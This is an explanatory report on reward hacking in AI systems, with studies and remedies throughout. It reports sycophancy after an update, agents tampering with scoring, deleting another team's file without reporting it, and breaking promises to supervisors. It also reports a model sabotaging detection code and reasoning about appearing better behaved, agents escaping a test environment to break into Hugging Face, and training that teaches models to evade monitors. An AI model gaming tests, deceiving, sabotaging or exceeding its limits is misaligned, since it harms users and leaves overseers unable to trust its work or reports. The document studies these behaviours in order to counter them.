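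OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on the weights:

| Weight on main signal and on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.3 (before the update) | 0.95 | 0.87 |
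| 1.0 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 (both changes) | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but the two together reward flattery.

Several checks before the release failed to stop it. OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, looked generally good. The small number of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results.

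The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it partly relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery during training, other people will probably do so during the test. The expert testers were a more independent source because they relied on different evidence.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. The episode is good evidence that high user ratings can accompany worse behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much of the change the ratings caused. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would block releases over it even when A/B tests look good.

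### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model trained on human ratings can learn to flatter the raters, and one trained on automatic tests can learn to pass them without doing the task. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this second kind of reward hacking can make a model behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests.

Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew it could cheat on. As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked about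 its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was.

Ordinary safety training on chat conversations only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Three countermeasures worked better, including preventing the cheating and using more varied situations in safety training.

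The third, inoculation prompting, changed the instructions instead of the reward. During training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They think a model ordinarily associates cheating with being untrustworthy in general, and that permission breaks this association.

The researchers had taught the model about cheating and selected tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows that the spread can happen but doesn't measure how often ordinary training causes it. But Anthropic used its real training tasks, so the result is more relevant than one from an artificial game.

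Cheating has also caused harm outside the laboratory. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### How often current agents cheat

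In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
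| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. This definition is broader than fooling an automatic test and closer to what an employer would worry about. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

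The cheating rate is a proxy for how an agent will behave at work, but it is an average over scenarios, so models that behave very differently can have the same rate. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's problem by not giving it that kind of task, but would have to check all of the second model's work.

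The results also depend on which scenarios the testers wrote. The rates will be too high for routine work if the testers chose situations that tempt agents to cheat, and too low if agents face stronger temptations at work than in the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so outsiders can't easily judge how realistic they are.

Detection is another source of error. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. The American standards agency NIST likewise cautions that its figures reflect what its detection tool found, not how a model behaves in absolute terms. False alarms matter most for models that rarely cheat. If a detector wrongly flagged one honest run in 200, a model that never cheated would still have a measured cheating rate of 0.5%, more than half of GPT-6.2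 Astra's. The same error would barely change Gemini 3.8 Flash's figure.

Agents may also behave differently in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents with experience of an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty.

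Catching the cheat did not reliably prevent more cheating. Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. These agents were not being trained, so their behaviour changed only because of what they had read. A single cheating rate for each model therefore can't describe how it will behave in every group.

The table is still useful. Its largest gap, between 0.8% and 62.8%, is far too wide for small detection errors to explain, so a buyer has good reason to prefer the models at the top. The gap between 0.8% and 1.1% is much less informative.

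### Siding with the grader

A model can have a low cheating rate because it aims to do what its users want, or because it expects graders to penalise cheating. The two motives look identical as long as graders reward good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart, and defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards.

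The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and gave them further training on invented articles and textbooks. One set stated that graders reward a certain style of programming while users prefer another, and the second set reversed the preferences. Neither copy received instructions about style during the test. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

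grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it).

If the first set of documents describes the grader as liking the style, a positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. Comparing two copies matters because a model might use a style more often just because it read about it, no matter who was said to like it.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The average gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between users, developers and an invented European law changed comparatively little. In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

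| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believing the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believing the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version already broke the promise about as often as it did in the 87% case. The large change therefore came from the model's belief that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred task completion. A developer who tested this model under a grader that appeared to reward honesty could get a reassuring result that poorly predicted its behaviour elsewhere.

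The measure passed two checks. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, each model's largest gap on short programming tasks was for the party it had been trained to favour. The average gap was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original.

There is less evidence that the growth is universal. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment using published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after training on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce it, or o3's may have been unusual. The versions of o3 in the original experiment had received no safety training, so the 87% was not measured on a product that people used.

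### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a way to study this question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One such pressure may come from task variety. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

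Training on many kinds of task can favor a general habit of working out what the grader wants over narrow tricks. Suppose a model has a narrow trick for each kind of task, with a starting weight of 1 in 100, and the general habit, with a starting weight of 1 in a million. Each training episode in which a strategy works raises its weight by 2%. After 1,000 episodes on one kind of task, both weights have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 10,000 times as strong. If the developer instead spreads the 1,000 episodes evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick works in only ten and its weight grows by 22%. The general habit works in all 1,000 and its weight grows about 400-million-fold, leaving it far stronger than any of the tricks.

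Training on varied tasks also favours doing the task properly, because that works across many kinds of task too. The two strategies earn the same reward except where the grader makes mistakes, and there reward-seeking earns more. The hypothesis is therefore most worrying for developers who add many new training tasks without checking the tests that score them.

### Stopping early and using several judges

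Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

Both methods can prevent the fall after the peak, but only if developers know where the peak is. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived suggests a rough starting point, which is to let the divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But as the earlier one-in-a-million example showed, limiting the divergence does little against a rare, highly rewarded cheat.

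Using several reward models addresses the proxy's errors more directly. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in a setup like Gao's, scoring answers cautiously, for example by the lowest score from any of several reward models, nearly eliminated the decline for best-of-n and reduced it for reinforcement learning. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. For example, if all of them overrate long answers, even the lowest score for a long answer will be too high.

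Developers can also collect new ratings as the model changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of answers it now scores. If the formula for reinforcement learning holds in each round, splitting a distance d into k rounds with a new reward model each time adds βd log k to the final gold score. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 in a single run and would reach 4.3 in four rounds covering the same distance. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but did not test it, and they expected it to fail if the rounds became too short.

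### Better tests and different instructions

Better scoring can remove an opportunity to cheat rather than limit how far a model exploits it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings when its reward depended on how alarming they were. When the reward instead depended on identifying a planted behaviour, the model learned to state conclusions it had not established.

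The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this reward proved harder to exploit. They also included models with no hidden behavior, to discourage false accusations. When these models made up half the training, the small model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The judge is still a proxy, but this is good evidence that the form of a reward can matter as much as what it measures.

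Penalising cheats that a monitor detects is riskier. A cheat that the monitor misses still earns the full reward, so training can replace obvious cheating with subtle cheating. The monitor then detects fewer cheats even if the model cheats just as often. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative. When a monitor detects a cheat, the method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Deleting them also prevented some cheats that the monitor had missed. The paper tests the method only on small models with simple monitors.

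Inoculation prompting has the most striking result of these remedies, a 75–90% reduction in other misbehaviour. It can stop cheating from spreading into sabotage or deception, but the model continues to cheat on the tasks themselves, so someone who needs working software still has to fix the tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.
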